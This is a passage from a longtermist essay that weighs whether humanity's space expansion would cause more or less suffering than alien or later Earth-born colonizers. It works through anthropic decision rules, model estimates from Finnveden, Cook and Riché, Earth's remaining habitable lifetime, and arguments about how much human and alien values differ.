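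Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), we reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen reference class. If the class contains only observers in our situation, the odds stay at 50:50, because both universes contain such observers and all of them see what we see. A wider class can change the odds. Suppose it includes every civilization that hasn't expanded yet, and that all of these are in our situation in the sparse universe but only a tenth are in the crowded one, where the rest appear at other times or can already see aliens. Our observations are then ten times as likely in the sparse universe, so the chance of the crowded universe falls to 9%.

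The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) weights each possible world by how many observers in our situation it contains. The crowded universe contains 100 times as many such observers, so its chance rises to 99%.

*Anthropic decision theory* (ADT) leaves the chances at 50:50 but counts a decision as made by every copy of the decider. In the crowded universe, a decision to expand therefore counts as made by 100 civilizations.

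To see what each rule recommends, suppose that a civilization like ours would cause 0.75 units of suffering per galaxy and that other civilizations would cause 1, as in Tomasik's second example. A negative number means that expansion prevents suffering.

| | Sparse universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under SSA (narrow class) or ADT | 50% | 50% |
| Chance under SIA | 1% | 99% |
| Suffering added if one civilization expands | 75 | −1.25 |
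| Suffering added if all civilizations in our situation expand | 75 | −125 |

Someone who uses SSA with the narrow class and counts only the effects of their own civilization expects expansion to add about 37 units of suffering, so they should not expand. Expansion prevents an expected 0.5 units under SIA and 25 under ADT, so someone using either of these should expand.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) and anthropic decision theory (ADT) always favor the same option in cases like this. Suppose a universe has probability *P* before anyone considers their own existence, and contains *N* civilizations in our situation, each of which would change total suffering by *v*. SIA multiplies the probability by *N*, and a decider then multiplies the result by *v*. ADT multiplies *v* by *N* and then by the original probability. Both give *P* × *N* × *v*. SIA also divides everything by a constant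 so that the probabilities add up to 1, but this doesn't change which option is best.

The agreement depends on adding up value over all beings. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows that altruists who care about the total act as if they accepted SIA, while those who care about the average act as if they accepted SSA. If every copy gains the same amount, the average rises by that amount whether there is one copy or a hundred. A suffering-focused view that sums suffering over all beings leads to the same behavior as total utilitarianism here, even though it ignores happiness.

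The best-known objection to SIA is Nick Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to find out whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher tells them not to bother, since SIA already makes the larger universe almost certain, and offers to bet on it at enormous odds. Armstrong thinks ADT removes the absurdity. A selfish philosopher would accept only even odds, because winnings that go to copies elsewhere are worth nothing to them. A philosopher who cared about everyone's winnings would take the extreme odds without having to be sure which universe they live in, but only because the larger universe contains so many philosophers making the same bet.

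This makes the recommendation easier to accept, though not everyone will accept it. The altruistic philosopher still acts exactly like someone who is certain that the universe is the larger one, and would keep doing so even after a great deal of evidence against it.

### Why counting copies doesn't favour ever more crowded universes

SIA and ADT favour crowded universes, but only up to a point. In a very crowded universe, someone would already have reached almost every civilization like ours, yet our sky is empty. The table below shows how these two considerations combine, using the formula from the physics of phase transitions for the chance that nobody has arrived.

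| Expected number of expanding civilizations that could have reached us by now | Civilizations like ours, if nobody interfered | Chance that nobody has reached a given one | Civilizations like ours that still see an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 99% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 37% | 368 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.005% | less than 1 |

The last column peaks when the expected number of earlier arrivals is one. Below one, making civilizations ten times as common creates nearly ten times as many copies of us, but above one, the extra civilizations mostly prevent one another from arising. SIA and ADT therefore give fairly definite answers even to people who start with almost no idea how common life is.

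Finnveden weighted universes in this way, and then by how much space Earth would get in each. On average, Earth gets 5% of the space it could reach. Without Earth, other civilizations would take 64% of that 5%, and 36% would stay empty. The 5% is ten times what Earth gets at the median density, so most of it comes from universes that are sparser than the median. The share that others would take ranges from 50% to 80% across his variants, but in a reply to a comment on his essay he allowed about 30% to 95%, partly because he hadn't modelled a sudden increase in life late in the universe's history.

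SIA favours universes in which hardly any civilizations go on to expand, because these can contain enormous numbers of civilizations like ours without any of them having reached us. In such universes, our own chances of expanding are poor. In Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applying SIA means dividing the prior probability of each possible fraction of civilizations that expand by the fraction itself, which raises the probability of 1% a hundredfold relative to that of 100%.

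This hardly affects *s*. What Earth's colonists do with other galaxies matters only if Earth sends colonists, and the chance of that is the same fraction, so multiplying by it cancels the advantage. Finnveden likewise concludes that poor odds of expanding shouldn't change what we do much, because they would imply many more copies of us, each with proportionally less influence over the distant future.

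### Cook's results under each rule

Cook ran one model under several rules, which makes it easier to see how much the rules matter. The columns correspond to three starting views about the number of hard steps. The middle column's view roughly resembles the estimate by Sandberg and colleagues.

| Weight on being alone in the observable universe | Few hard steps | Middle view | Many hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
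| SIA | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| ADT, for people who sum value | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, for people who average value | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| SSA, class of all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, class of civilizations that haven't expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |

The percentages in the ADT rows are the weight a decider should give to the possibility, not its probability. Someone who sums value should act as if about 40 expanding civilizations will arise in the region Earth could affect.

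Under SIA, and under ADT for people who sum value, it is almost certain that many expanding civilizations exist, whatever one's starting view. The last row gives the opposite result: on the middle view, there is about an 85% chance that no other expanding civilization is in our future light cone. *s* can then be at most 15%, and is probably much lower, because Earth would claim far more space in the universes where it has no competition.

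The SSA results are less stable than they appear in the table, because they depend on whether planets around long-lived stars are habitable. When Cook assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, and started from deliberately uninformative views about everything else, the figure in the last row fell to 59%. It fell to 40% on the weaker assumption that no other civilization has reached us yet, rather than that none is visible. In a universe full of long-lived habitable planets, a civilization as early as ours is unusual unless others will soon fill the available space.

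### Riché's 84%

Riché's 2025 estimate puts Finnveden's and Cook's results in the same terms. Both columns average over resources, as the break-even condition requires.

| Value of *s* | Finnveden's model | Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| Only direct causal effects count | at most 1% | at most 50% |
| A decision counts for all exact copies | 64% | 84% |

Riché read the 84% off Cook's published graphs, which show how much of Earth's territory would stay empty without Earth. A first estimate by eye gave an average of 18%, and measuring the areas in pixels gave 16%, which leaves 84%. An error of a few points would be small compared with the other uncertainties. If we weight universes only by the number of copies, and not by how much space each copy gets, the 84% becomes 90%.

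The figures in the upper row are cruder. Riché used each model's probabilities, before any weighting by copies, to find the chance that a region the size of the reachable universe would produce at least three expanding civilizations. That chance is 1% in Finnveden's model and 50% in Cook's. Riché treats these as upper limits because Earth would claim most of the galaxies in the emptier universes. They aren't quite strict limits, since one or two other civilizations could take some of the galaxies Earth didn't claim.

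The starting view matters more in some rows than in others. If only direct effects count, the fiftyfold gap between the models mostly reflects different guesses about how hard it is for life to begin. Counting copies shrinks the gap to 20 points because it puts nearly all the weight on the narrow range of densities where copies of us are plentiful.

Riché goes further, arguing that greater uncertainty about the density makes a high *s* more likely, as long as the added uncertainty includes densities around one per reachable universe. This is plausible when copies count, because the weighting then favors the crowded part of the starting range. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who counts only direct effects. Finnveden starts with a far wider range than Cook and gets a lower figure, though their models also differ in other ways.

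Some of the remaining gap between 64% and 84% may come from what each model holds fixed. Finnveden changed the timing of planets and evolution in separate runs, while Cook let several of these quantities vary at once. Late timing means that more civilizations appear when ours did, so it should get more weight if weight depends on the number of copies. Finnveden calculated that his latest scenario, with a share of 81%, should get about 7.5 times as much weight as his main one, and that the main one should get about 6 times as much as the earliest, which has a share of 49%.

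Finnveden didn't combine these into a new average, but if the three scenarios were equally plausible to begin with, *s* would be 78%. If the early and late scenarios had only a 10% chance each, it would be 72%. Both figures are closer to Cook's result than 64% is.

### Whether copies should count

*Causal decision theory* ranks actions by what they cause. A choice on Earth doesn't affect what a copy of the decision-maker does in a distant galaxy, so the copy's choice is irrelevant. *Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by what we should expect to be true if we take them. An exact copy facing the same choice will make the same decision, so someone who decides to expand should expect every such copy to expand too.

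Riché associates the upper row of the table with causal decision theory and the lower row with evidential decision theory. This is right only if the causal decision theorist rejects SIA. Armstrong points out that a causal decision theorist who accepts SIA generally makes the same choices as an evidential decision theorist who accepts SSA. In the example with two universes, the causal theorist multiplies the chance of the crowded universe by 100, and the evidential theorist multiplies the stakes there by 100. Someone who combined SIA with evidential decision theory would do both, giving the crowded universe 10,000 times the weight of the sparse one. This counts the same copies twice, which seems hard to justify.

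The evidential argument also requires copies to exist, and they probably do if the universe is big enough. Cook cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that the nearest identical copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away. In a finite universe whose starting conditions could vary continuously, exact copies might not exist. SIA doesn't require copies, because it uses the number of observers each possible universe would contain, even if only one of those universes is real.

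Riché suggests that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should still follow evidential decision theory, because the stakes are much larger under it. Suppose both universes in the example were a million times larger, with a million times as many civilizations. Causal decision theory combined with SSA would still imply that expansion adds 37 units of suffering, but evidential decision theory would imply that expansion prevents 25 million. Someone who multiplied the stakes under each theory by their confidence in it would then expand even if they were only 1% confident in evidential decision theory.

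Riché admits that this step isn't fully rigorous, and it is the weakest one in the case for the lower row. It assumes that the stakes under the two theories can be compared on a common scale, which a causal decision theorist has no reason to grant. It also lets a theory that one finds very unlikely determine the conclusion just by multiplying the stakes, much as the presumptuous philosopher does.

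An infinite universe creates a further difficulty, because even a sparsely populated one would contain infinitely many copies of us. Armstrong notes that SIA fails when the expected number of observers is infinite. Finnveden and Cook avoid the problem by comparing the number of copies in a very large but finite region. That seems reasonable if the universe is much the same everywhere, but nobody has firmly justified it.

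### When other civilizations' choices track ours

Counting exact copies of Earth changes how much weight each universe receives, but not who would replace Earth in any of them. The copies are much too far away to compete for Laniakea. If they all stayed at home, unrelated civilizations near each copy would take just as many of its galaxies as if only that copy had stayed.

If nearby aliens' choices also correlate with ours, which could happen even if they aren't copies of us, some of the aliens who might have replaced us would stay home whenever we did. An evidential decision theorist should therefore use a lower *s*.

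Tomasik expects this effect to be small because he assumes that the correlations between civilizations on different planets are small. Even the effect of a strong correlation depends on the density of civilizations. The next table shows the chance that another civilization eventually takes a galaxy that Earth would have reached first. The columns show how many of the potential replacements stay at home whenever Earth does.

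| Expected number of later arrivals | None | A quarter | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 7% | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 63% | 53% | 39% | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 92% | 0 |

In the most crowded case, losing half of the replacement civilizations hardly matters because the rest would colonize the same space. A correlation has to be nearly perfect to empty a crowded universe. Correlation matters more at intermediate densities, where a galaxy might have only one or two civilizations that could colonize it.

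The size of the effect also depends on why Earth doesn't expand. If an asteroid kills everyone, that is almost no evidence about aliens, so *s* stays the same. If people consider the question carefully and decide against colonization, aliens who reason similarly may do the same. If a new technology destroys civilization, the same technology may be destroying others, again leaving fewer to colonize in our place. A causal decision theorist would use any such evidence to predict how full the universe will be, but wouldn't count aliens staying home as a benefit of our staying home.

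Riché has a separate measure for correlated groups, which compares what the whole group would claim with how much of that would stay unclaimed if no member expanded. If the group contains only exact copies, this measure gives the same result as the one for Earth alone. The results can differ for wider groups, for which Riché gives no values.

Riché argues instead that stronger correlations should raise *s*. Exact copies of us must see an empty sky, so very crowded universes contain few of them and get little weight. But if our choices also tell us something about civilizations that resemble ours but arose at a different time, the weight on crowded universes no longer falls as the density rises, and *s* could be higher than 84%. Many of these civilizations would exist in crowded universes, including early civilizations that went on to claim a lot of space. Riché adds that everyone who shapes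 an expanding civilization may be correlated with us to some degree, and that they so outnumber our exact copies that even a weak correlation might dominate.

The two effects work against each other, and counting only one would be inconsistent. If our choices are good enough evidence about other colonizers to change the weights, they are also evidence about whether those colonizers would replace us. For example, suppose two universes start with equal weight, one with an expected 1 later arrival per galaxy and the other with 5. Without correlation, *s* is 81%. Now suppose a correlation moves 90% of the weight to the more crowded universe. If half of the potential replacements follow Earth's choice, *s* rises to 87%. If three quarters follow, it falls to 66%, and if all of them follow, it is zero. Riché's claim seems right for weak and moderate correlations but wrong for very strong ones.

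In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, a later post in the series, Riché gives reasons to expect those who shape expanding civilizations to have similar values and abilities, since they have all come through nearly winner-takes-all races, evolutionary pressures and other filters. Such filters would tend to select for wanting to expand. If Earth decided to stay at home, that would be evidence that it wasn't a typical member of this group, so its decision would be only weak evidence about what typical members will do. Expanding civilizations could therefore resemble one another even if Tomasik is right that our staying at home would hardly lower *s*.

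### The estimates and the 0.75 threshold

In Tomasik's second example, expansion is the lesser harm only if *s* is above 0.75. Finnveden's 64% is below this threshold and Riché's 84% is above it, but the margins are small, with expansion adding 0.11 units at 64% and preventing 0.09 at 84%. Reweighting Finnveden's scenarios gave 72% or 78%, depending on how plausible the extreme ones are, and these figures also fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

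If copies don't count and we reject SIA, the result is much clearer. Expansion adds at least 0.25 units if *s* is at most 50%, and at least 0.74 units if *s* is at most 1%.

The threshold for *s* rises with *q*, the chance that an unaligned AI runs the expansion. With Tomasik's densities, if *s* is 64%, expansion is the lesser harm only if *q* is below 28%. If *s* is 84%, *q* can be as high as 68%. Neither estimate of *s* is high enough if *q* is 80%.

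## Later colonizers from Earth and the cost of delay

The estimates of *s* so far count only aliens, not any species that might build an expanding civilization on Earth after humans died out. Riché warns that the 84% may therefore be too low, perhaps much too low.

Successor species matter most to people who expect few aliens, because someone who thinks humanity is alone in the reachable universe would otherwise set *s* to zero. The possibility of a successor also doesn't depend on counting copies, because the successor would evolve on Earth as a direct result of humans' disappearance.

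Let *r* be the chance that Earth produces another expanding civilization after humans are gone. If that civilization would take everything aliens left unclaimed, *s* equals the aliens' share plus *r* times the remainder.

| Share that aliens would take | *s* if *r* is 10% | *s* if *r* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Finnveden's model, direct effects only) | 11% | 41% |
| 50% (Cook's model, direct effects only) | 55% | 70% |
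| 64% (Finnveden's model, counting copies) | 68% | 78% |
| 84% (Cook's model, counting copies) | 86% | 90% |

In the table, *r* is equally high for crowded and empty universes, which may be wrong. If the universe is empty because life rarely starts, as in the model by Sandberg and colleagues, Earth has already passed the difficult step, and a successor could still be likely. If it is empty because animals almost never evolve the ability to build advanced technology, a successor on Earth is about as unlikely as a civilization elsewhere.

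### How long Earth will stay habitable

Brauner and Grosse-Holz say a successor would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve, while Riché says it would have one to two billion. The more accurate figure depends on what kind of animal the successor would be.

The Sun will brighten by about 9% over the next billion years. As this warms the climate, rainwater will dissolve rock faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Most researchers used to expect the loss of carbon dioxide to starve land plants in about a billion years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) argues that the rate at which rock dissolves depends less on temperature than earlier models assumed. Carbon dioxide would then fall more slowly, and plants would last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years before heat killed them. The upper figure assumes that plants can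 tolerate 65°C, as one grass does in geothermal soil with the help of a virus-infected fungus.

*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) used a three-dimensional climate model to study two extremes, and found similar dates. If carbon dioxide falls fast enough to keep the temperature constant, plants last another 1.35 to 1.84 billion years, depending on how little carbon dioxide they can live on. If it doesn't fall at all, they last 1.68 to 1.87 billion years. But climate models give different dates for when the oceans will start to boil away, and one cited in the paper puts this only 1.1 billion years from now.

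Animals also need oxygen. *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021) estimates that oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years. Large animals and open fires need far more than 1%, so a billion years is probably a generous limit for a technological successor.

Mammals may have much less time. In about 250 million years, the continents will merge into a supercontinent with a hot, dry interior and more volcanic carbon dioxide. *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly* (Farnsworth, Lo and Valdes, 2023) predicts a mass extinction of mammals. Up to 92% of the planet could be uninhabitable to them, according to Scientific American's *Pangaea Ultima, the Next Supercontinent, May Doom Mammals to Far-Future Extinction*. Some might survive elsewhere and spread again later.

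### Whether intelligence would evolve again

Surviving animals would have a long head start over life on a new planet because they already have complex cells and nervous systems. Riché also thinks it plausible that life tends to become more intelligent over time. Chimpanzees and bonobos, which last shared an ancestor with humans about 7 million years ago, already make tools. Live Science's *When humans are gone, what animals might evolve to have our smarts* suggests that apes might need hundreds of thousands or millions of years to make sophisticated, human-like tools.

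However, the ancestors of today's chimpanzees had the same 7 million years and did not build a civilization. The human timetable comes from a lineage that succeeded, so it may be far shorter than the typical one.

If Carter is right about what we can infer from our own existence, the fact that civilization evolved once on Earth is weak evidence of how long it usually takes. The long wait beforehand is more informative. Oxygen has been at levels suitable for humans for about 400 million years, and as far as we know no earlier animal built a civilization. The table shows what different average waiting times would imply if the chance of civilization evolving were the same in every million years.

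| Average wait for a technological species | Chance of none in 400 million years | Chance of one in the next 250 million years | Chance of one in the next billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million years | 0.03% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 400 million years | 37% | 46% | 92% |
| 10 billion years | 96% | 2% | 10% |
| 100 billion years | 99.6% | 0.2% | 1% |

Earth's history is strong evidence against the top row but doesn't help much in choosing among the other three. That choice depends largely on whether the last transition, from clever animals to a civilization, was a hard step. The hard-steps model assumes it was, which puts us in the lower rows. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the second row is more plausible.

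Graham and colleagues point out that a longer future for life on Earth implies fewer hard steps. If plants last another 1.86 billion years, the estimate is two or three steps instead of the usual four or five. That should make intelligent life elsewhere seem somewhat less unlikely. It raises the chance of a successor on Earth much less, because a successor would still have to repeat the last step, however improbable that step is.

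A successor would also have to avoid destroying itself. Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, compares humanity's chance of surviving with the chance that intelligent life would evolve again multiplied by the chance that it would then survive. Tonn concludes that humans give life from Earth its best chance of surviving, because extinction would be preferable only if that product exceeded humanity's own chance. In a comparison of future suffering, the product is roughly *r*, if a species that survives also expands. If each factor were 50%, *r* would be about 25%.

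### What different catastrophes leave behind

*r* also depends on the cause of human extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect some other life to survive most causes, with exceptions for unaligned AI, some forms of nanotechnology and some cosmic disasters.

An engineered pandemic could spare nearly all other species. But the great apes are the most likely to catch a disease designed for humans, and most of them are already endangered. If they died too, a successor would have to come from more distant relatives, such as monkeys or rodents. Primates took roughly 100 million years to evolve from ancestors they shared with rodents, so a similar delay is a reasonable guess if anything like humans evolved again.

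Nuclear war is much more likely to leave human survivors than to kill everyone, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the same is true of pandemics. The survivors could rebuild within centuries or millennia, a negligible delay on this scale. Such a war would matter mainly because it could affect who eventually expanded. Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry that a destabilized world might develop AI in an arms race, which would raise *q*, or that its survivors' values would be worse than ours, which could raise *h*.

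An unaligned AI is the least likely to leave room for a successor. If it expands, it colonizes the galaxies itself. If it stays on Earth but keeps running, it may well prevent any rival from evolving, by destroying the biosphere or guarding the planet. Other animals would have a chance to evolve into a successor only if the AI killed everyone and then broke down.

| Catastrophe | Who might expand from Earth later | Rough delay |
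|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or pandemic with human survivors | Humans | Centuries or millennia |
| Pandemic that kills all humans but not the apes | Descendants of apes | Millions of years |
| Pandemic or war that also kills the apes | Descendants of monkeys, rodents or other animals | Around 100 million years or more |
| Unaligned AI that stays on Earth and keeps running | Probably nobody | |

The estimate of *s* should be higher for a pandemic than for an AI that never leaves Earth, even if the expected number of aliens is the same.

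### Galaxies and stars lost to delay

Later colonizers can claim less, because more galaxies have moved out of reach and more stars have burned out. Finnveden's figures for earlier and later departures imply that the reachable volume shrinks by about 2% every 100 million years. A successor that set out at the end of Earth's habitable period, a billion years from now, could still reach about 83% of the volume that colonists leaving today could, and could certainly reach Laniakea.

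A decision to stay on Earth would have to hold for many billions of years to keep the galaxies empty. If people's descendants reversed it after 100 million years, they would still colonize 98% of the space they would have colonized without the delay.

The loss from burned-out stars is harder to estimate. In a footnote that warns that the guesses are speculative, Riché divides the possibilities into three:

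- There is a 50% chance that the most important resource is dark energy, dark matter or free hydrogen and helium. These decay slowly or not at all.
- There is a 20% chance that stars matter most but Earth produces another expanding civilization, so the delay is short.
- There is a 30% chance that stars matter most and the delay is long. It might be anywhere from zero to 40 billion years, so Riché uses an average of 20 billion. Orange dwarfs, which are somewhat smaller than the Sun and last about 100 billion years, would lose about 20% of their energy in that time.

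Multiplying 30% by 20% gives an expected loss of 6%, which reduces the 84% to 79%.

The loss depends heavily on the first guess. Nobody knows how to run a civilization on dark energy or dark matter. If stars were certain to matter most, and the other two possibilities kept their proportions, the loss would double to 12%. That would put *s* at 74%, just below the 75% that Tomasik's second example requires. It could be lower still, because Riché estimates that about half of all stellar mass is in stars like the Sun or larger, which burn out in roughly 3 to 10 billion years. Riché gives these stars little weight because many would be dead before even humanity's colonists arrived, but that doesn't apply to the ones nearby.

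On the other hand, Riché's second guess implies a fairly high *r*. It gives successors 20 of the 50 percentage points in which stars matter most, which is a 40% chance that one appears. The correction shortens the delay to account for this chance but doesn't add the successor's galaxies to the 84%. Adding them raises *s* to 90%, and reducing that by 6% for decay brings it to 85%. For a catastrophe that spares other animals, the two corrections nearly cancel out.

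### A late successor and late aliens

DiGiovanni's objection that late colonizers command a smaller region, and so can cause less suffering, applies much more strongly to aliens than to successors. Suppose that humans could have claimed 100 galaxies full of Sun-like stars that each last 10 billion years. Instead, either a successor species sets out from Earth 100 million years late, or a single alien civilization sets out from elsewhere 5 billion years late. For simplicity, assume that each colonizer is as late in reaching the galaxies it claims as it was in setting out.

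| | Successor, 100 million years late | Aliens, 5 billion years late |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies still within reach | 98 | at most about 40 |
| Share of each star's energy left | 99% | 50% |
| Resources claimed, as a share of humanity's | 97% | at most about 20% |
| How many times as bad as humans they must be for human expansion to be the lesser harm | 1.03 | at least 5 |

The 40 galaxies are an upper limit because the aliens' reach would be centred on their own planet and might only partly overlap with Earth's. If the stars were orange dwarfs instead, 95% of the energy would be left when the aliens arrived, and they could claim up to 38% of humanity's resources. Several alien civilizations could together take more than one could.

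The last row assumes that the colonists are certain to come. A successor with a one-in-five chance of expanding would claim an expected 19% of humanity's resources, about as much as aliens who were certain to come but set out 5 billion years late.

If aliens are closer, they could arrive while the successor is still evolving. By Hanson and colleagues' estimates, a successor that needed several hundred million years to evolve might find most nearby galaxies taken, or might never get the chance to evolve. In that case, aliens would take humanity's place instead of the successor, and the delay would not be very long.

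## Whether other colonizers would cause more suffering than humans' descendants

To compare the suffering, we need to know who would take the galaxies that Earth leaves, when they would take them, and how *a*, the suffering these colonizers would cause per unit of resources, compares with *h*, the figure for an aligned civilization from Earth. Tomasik's examples assume, for the sake of argument, that *a* is twice *h*. The reasons for the common intuition that humans would do better than random aliens are weaker than they look. This is partly because several of them are reasons to expect more *good* from humans, and a civilization can create more good without causing less suffering.

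### Whether humans are unusually compassionate

Tomasik gives two reasons to think that humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization. First, humans seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, which he attributes partly to parental impulses and partly to trade. Second, people tend to agree more with their own society's morals than with those of a random other society, because of their upbringing and human biology.

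If only fairly empathetic animals build civilizations, humans could be much kinder than most animals and still be average among the species that reach space. The comparison with animals would then be weak evidence about other colonizers. Tomasik concedes that any technologically advanced species would have some of the causes of human empathy. A species that didn't care for its young could hardly teach them metallurgy, and one that didn't trade would struggle to make computer chips.

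*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes another passage, in which Tomasik imagines other species in our place. He suggests that bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilization than ours, while chimpanzees or killer whales might have built a much less compassionate one. He thinks a replacement would plausibly be less compassionate on balance, because humans value compassion a lot and a random species probably values something else more. Simon Knutsson objected that any species able to colonize space would probably have learned to cooperate instead of fighting endlessly, which suggests it would be more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that a species could also curb its infighting through authoritarian rule or through loyalty that didn't extend beyond an in-group.

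A problem with the argument from shared morals is that an alien version of Tomasik could use it to prefer aliens. Both could be right about which civilization shares more of their own morals, but at most one could be right about which would cause less suffering. Most people aren't suffering-focused, and many want wilderness and more life, so someone who cares mainly about suffering could agree with humanity more than with aliens on most questions and still expect humanity to cause more suffering.

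Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for preferring human colonists on the grounds that our considered values probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain. This argument has the same weakness. They place future agents' preferences on a spectrum. Parallel preferences match our considered ones, anti-parallel preferences value exactly what we disvalue, and orthogonal preferences, in the middle, are about things we consider neutral. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preferences that drift away from ours will usually end up orthogonal, because there are vastly more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposite. But they also point out that agents with orthogonal preferences could do terrible harm as a side effect. Sharing more of our values would make human colonists better at creating what we want, but it would reduce the side effects only if those values included enough concern for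 the victims to affect what the colonists did.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that even a little concern for sentient tools could make a large difference, because people designing a digital mind would probably prefer it to have a good life if that took little effort. Nobody knows what the welfare of such minds would be by default. Evolution may have made pain in animals more intense than pleasure, but it wouldn't have shaped minds that someone designed. If their default welfare is bad but easy to improve, colonists who care slightly could cause much less suffering than colonists who don't care at all. This seems the best available reason to expect humans' descendants to cause less suffering than alien colonizers, although it also applies to any aliens who care slightly.

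DiGiovanni's 2021 reply listed evidence from human history on both sides. In humanity's favour, people have extended moral concern beyond their tribes to other humans, and partly to animals. Against it, factory farming has grown exponentially, there were repeated genocides in the 19th and 20th centuries, and humans engage in planned aggression to a degree unique among primates. DiGiovanni added that someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, and that people may find it even harder to empathize with artificial minds than with animals.

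This record is a good reason not to assume that *h* is low. It is much weaker evidence about whether *h* is lower than *a*, because aliens with the same technology might have done the same things. Factory farming required refrigeration, antibiotics and cheap grain, which no other species on Earth has had.

### Minds that suffer in familiar ways

Tomasik also argues that, apart from any difference in compassion, humans' descendants might cause more suffering than aliens because the minds they created would be more like ours. These descendants would tend to simulate things close to themselves, perhaps nature for its beauty, laboratory animals for science, and pets for company. A random alien civilization might run just as many simulations, but of creatures whose inner workings we wouldn't recognize as suffering.

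How much the unfamiliarity of alien minds matters depends partly on what suffering is. If a process counts as suffering only when we would, on reflection, care about it as we care about pain, then unfamiliar minds are less likely to suffer. If suffering is a fact about a mind regardless of who is judging, unfamiliarity only makes it harder for us to detect, and we have less reason to expect alien minds to be free of it.

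Tomasik thinks it moderately likely that consciousness is fairly common among intelligent civilizations, because it seems to have evolved convergently among animals on Earth and seems useful for planning and for modelling oneself. He admits that he may just lack the imagination to conceive of intelligence without it. Nate Soares is more doubtful, suspecting that consciousness is a fairly accidental product of our evolutionary history, and gives odds of only 1:2 or 1:3 that many advanced alien species are sentient. Even if aliens aren't sentient, their galaxies could still contain suffering, because they could simulate or farm creatures that are.

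Suppose there is a 90% chance that software run by humans' descendants could suffer, and a 30% chance for software run by aliens. For *a* to equal *h*, aliens whose software could suffer would have to cause three times as much suffering as humans' descendants whose software could suffer. For *a* to be twice *h*, they would have to cause six times as much. If the chances were 90% and 80%, these multiples would be only about 1.1 and 2.3.

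The difference should be largest for simulations that people run because they find them interesting, and smaller for suffering subroutines, which Tomasik thinks might emerge in any advanced AI. Familiarity might also help the victims, because humans are more likely to notice and care when a human-like mind is in pain.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) recounts the astronomer Milan Ćirković's suggestion that consciousness helps organisms cope with surprises and might gradually disappear in a civilization that had fully adapted to its surroundings. If so, suffering might eventually fade from very old civilizations, but that would lower *h* as well as *a*.

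### Goals that have nothing to do with ours

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model allows for aliens whose goals are unrelated to ours, and who therefore create less of both value and disvalue. DiGiovanni counts this possibility as weak evidence against preferring human colonists, but doubts that such aliens would cause much less suffering. On many views, intense pain is enough to make a world very bad, but a very good world requires a combination of things such as knowledge, friendship and variety. Aliens with unrelated goals could therefore create almost nothing we value and still cause a lot of suffering.

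It helps to separate the suffering by its cause.

| Source of suffering | Who would have a reason to create it | If aliens' goals are unrelated to ours |
|---|---|---|
| Learning software, experiments and simulations used as tools | Almost anyone | About as much as from humans who take no care |
| Wildlife, pets and simulated history | Those who value life or stories about it | Probably less |
| Deliberate cruelty | Sadists, and those seeking revenge or making threats | Probably less |

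Indifferent aliens would therefore cause more suffering than humans only if the care humans took over their tools prevented more suffering than humans added through their fondness for wildlife and simulated history and through occasional cruelty. Suppose that tools would cause 1.2 units of suffering if nobody took any care, and that the other human sources would add 0.4 units. If care halves the suffering from tools, humans cause 1 unit in total and aliens cause 1.2. If care reduces it by only a quarter, humans cause 1.3 units, which is more than the aliens cause.

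The outcome in the last row could matter more than its rarity suggests. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that minds built to suffer would produce much more suffering per unit of resources than minds built to do a job, because the designers of useful minds aren't trying to cause suffering. They also expect far more resources to go to creating happy minds than miserable ones, which reassures a classical utilitarian much more than someone who gives priority to reducing suffering. Aliens who took no interest in anyone's experiences would not build minds to be happy or to suffer.

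### Reasons to expect civilizations to be alike

Other colonizers might differ little from humans' descendants if every civilization that reaches space has come through much the same process. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* bases its Civ-Similarity Hypothesis on the default that we should assume humanity is typical if we know nothing about how human ancestry affects what a civilization does with its resources. Riché then argues that the civilizations that matter are probably less varied than people imagine.

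The relevant aliens are those who most influence the civilizations that spread. On Earth these might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top ten thousand if power is less concentrated. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, Riché sets out the nearly winner-takes-all races that select them:

- Carbon-based life in water probably gives rise to civilizations sooner and more often than other chemistries do, so its descendants claim most of the resources.
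- Only some planets suit complex life. A small one tends to lose its atmosphere, and a very large one may have violent storms and gravity too strong for large animals.
- One intelligent species comes to dominate each planet. It is probably social, lives on land and has something like hands.
- Some regions, states and companies industrialize or develop AI before the others.
- A few individuals end up shaping the first superintelligent AI. They are probably ambitious, technically minded and good at working with others.

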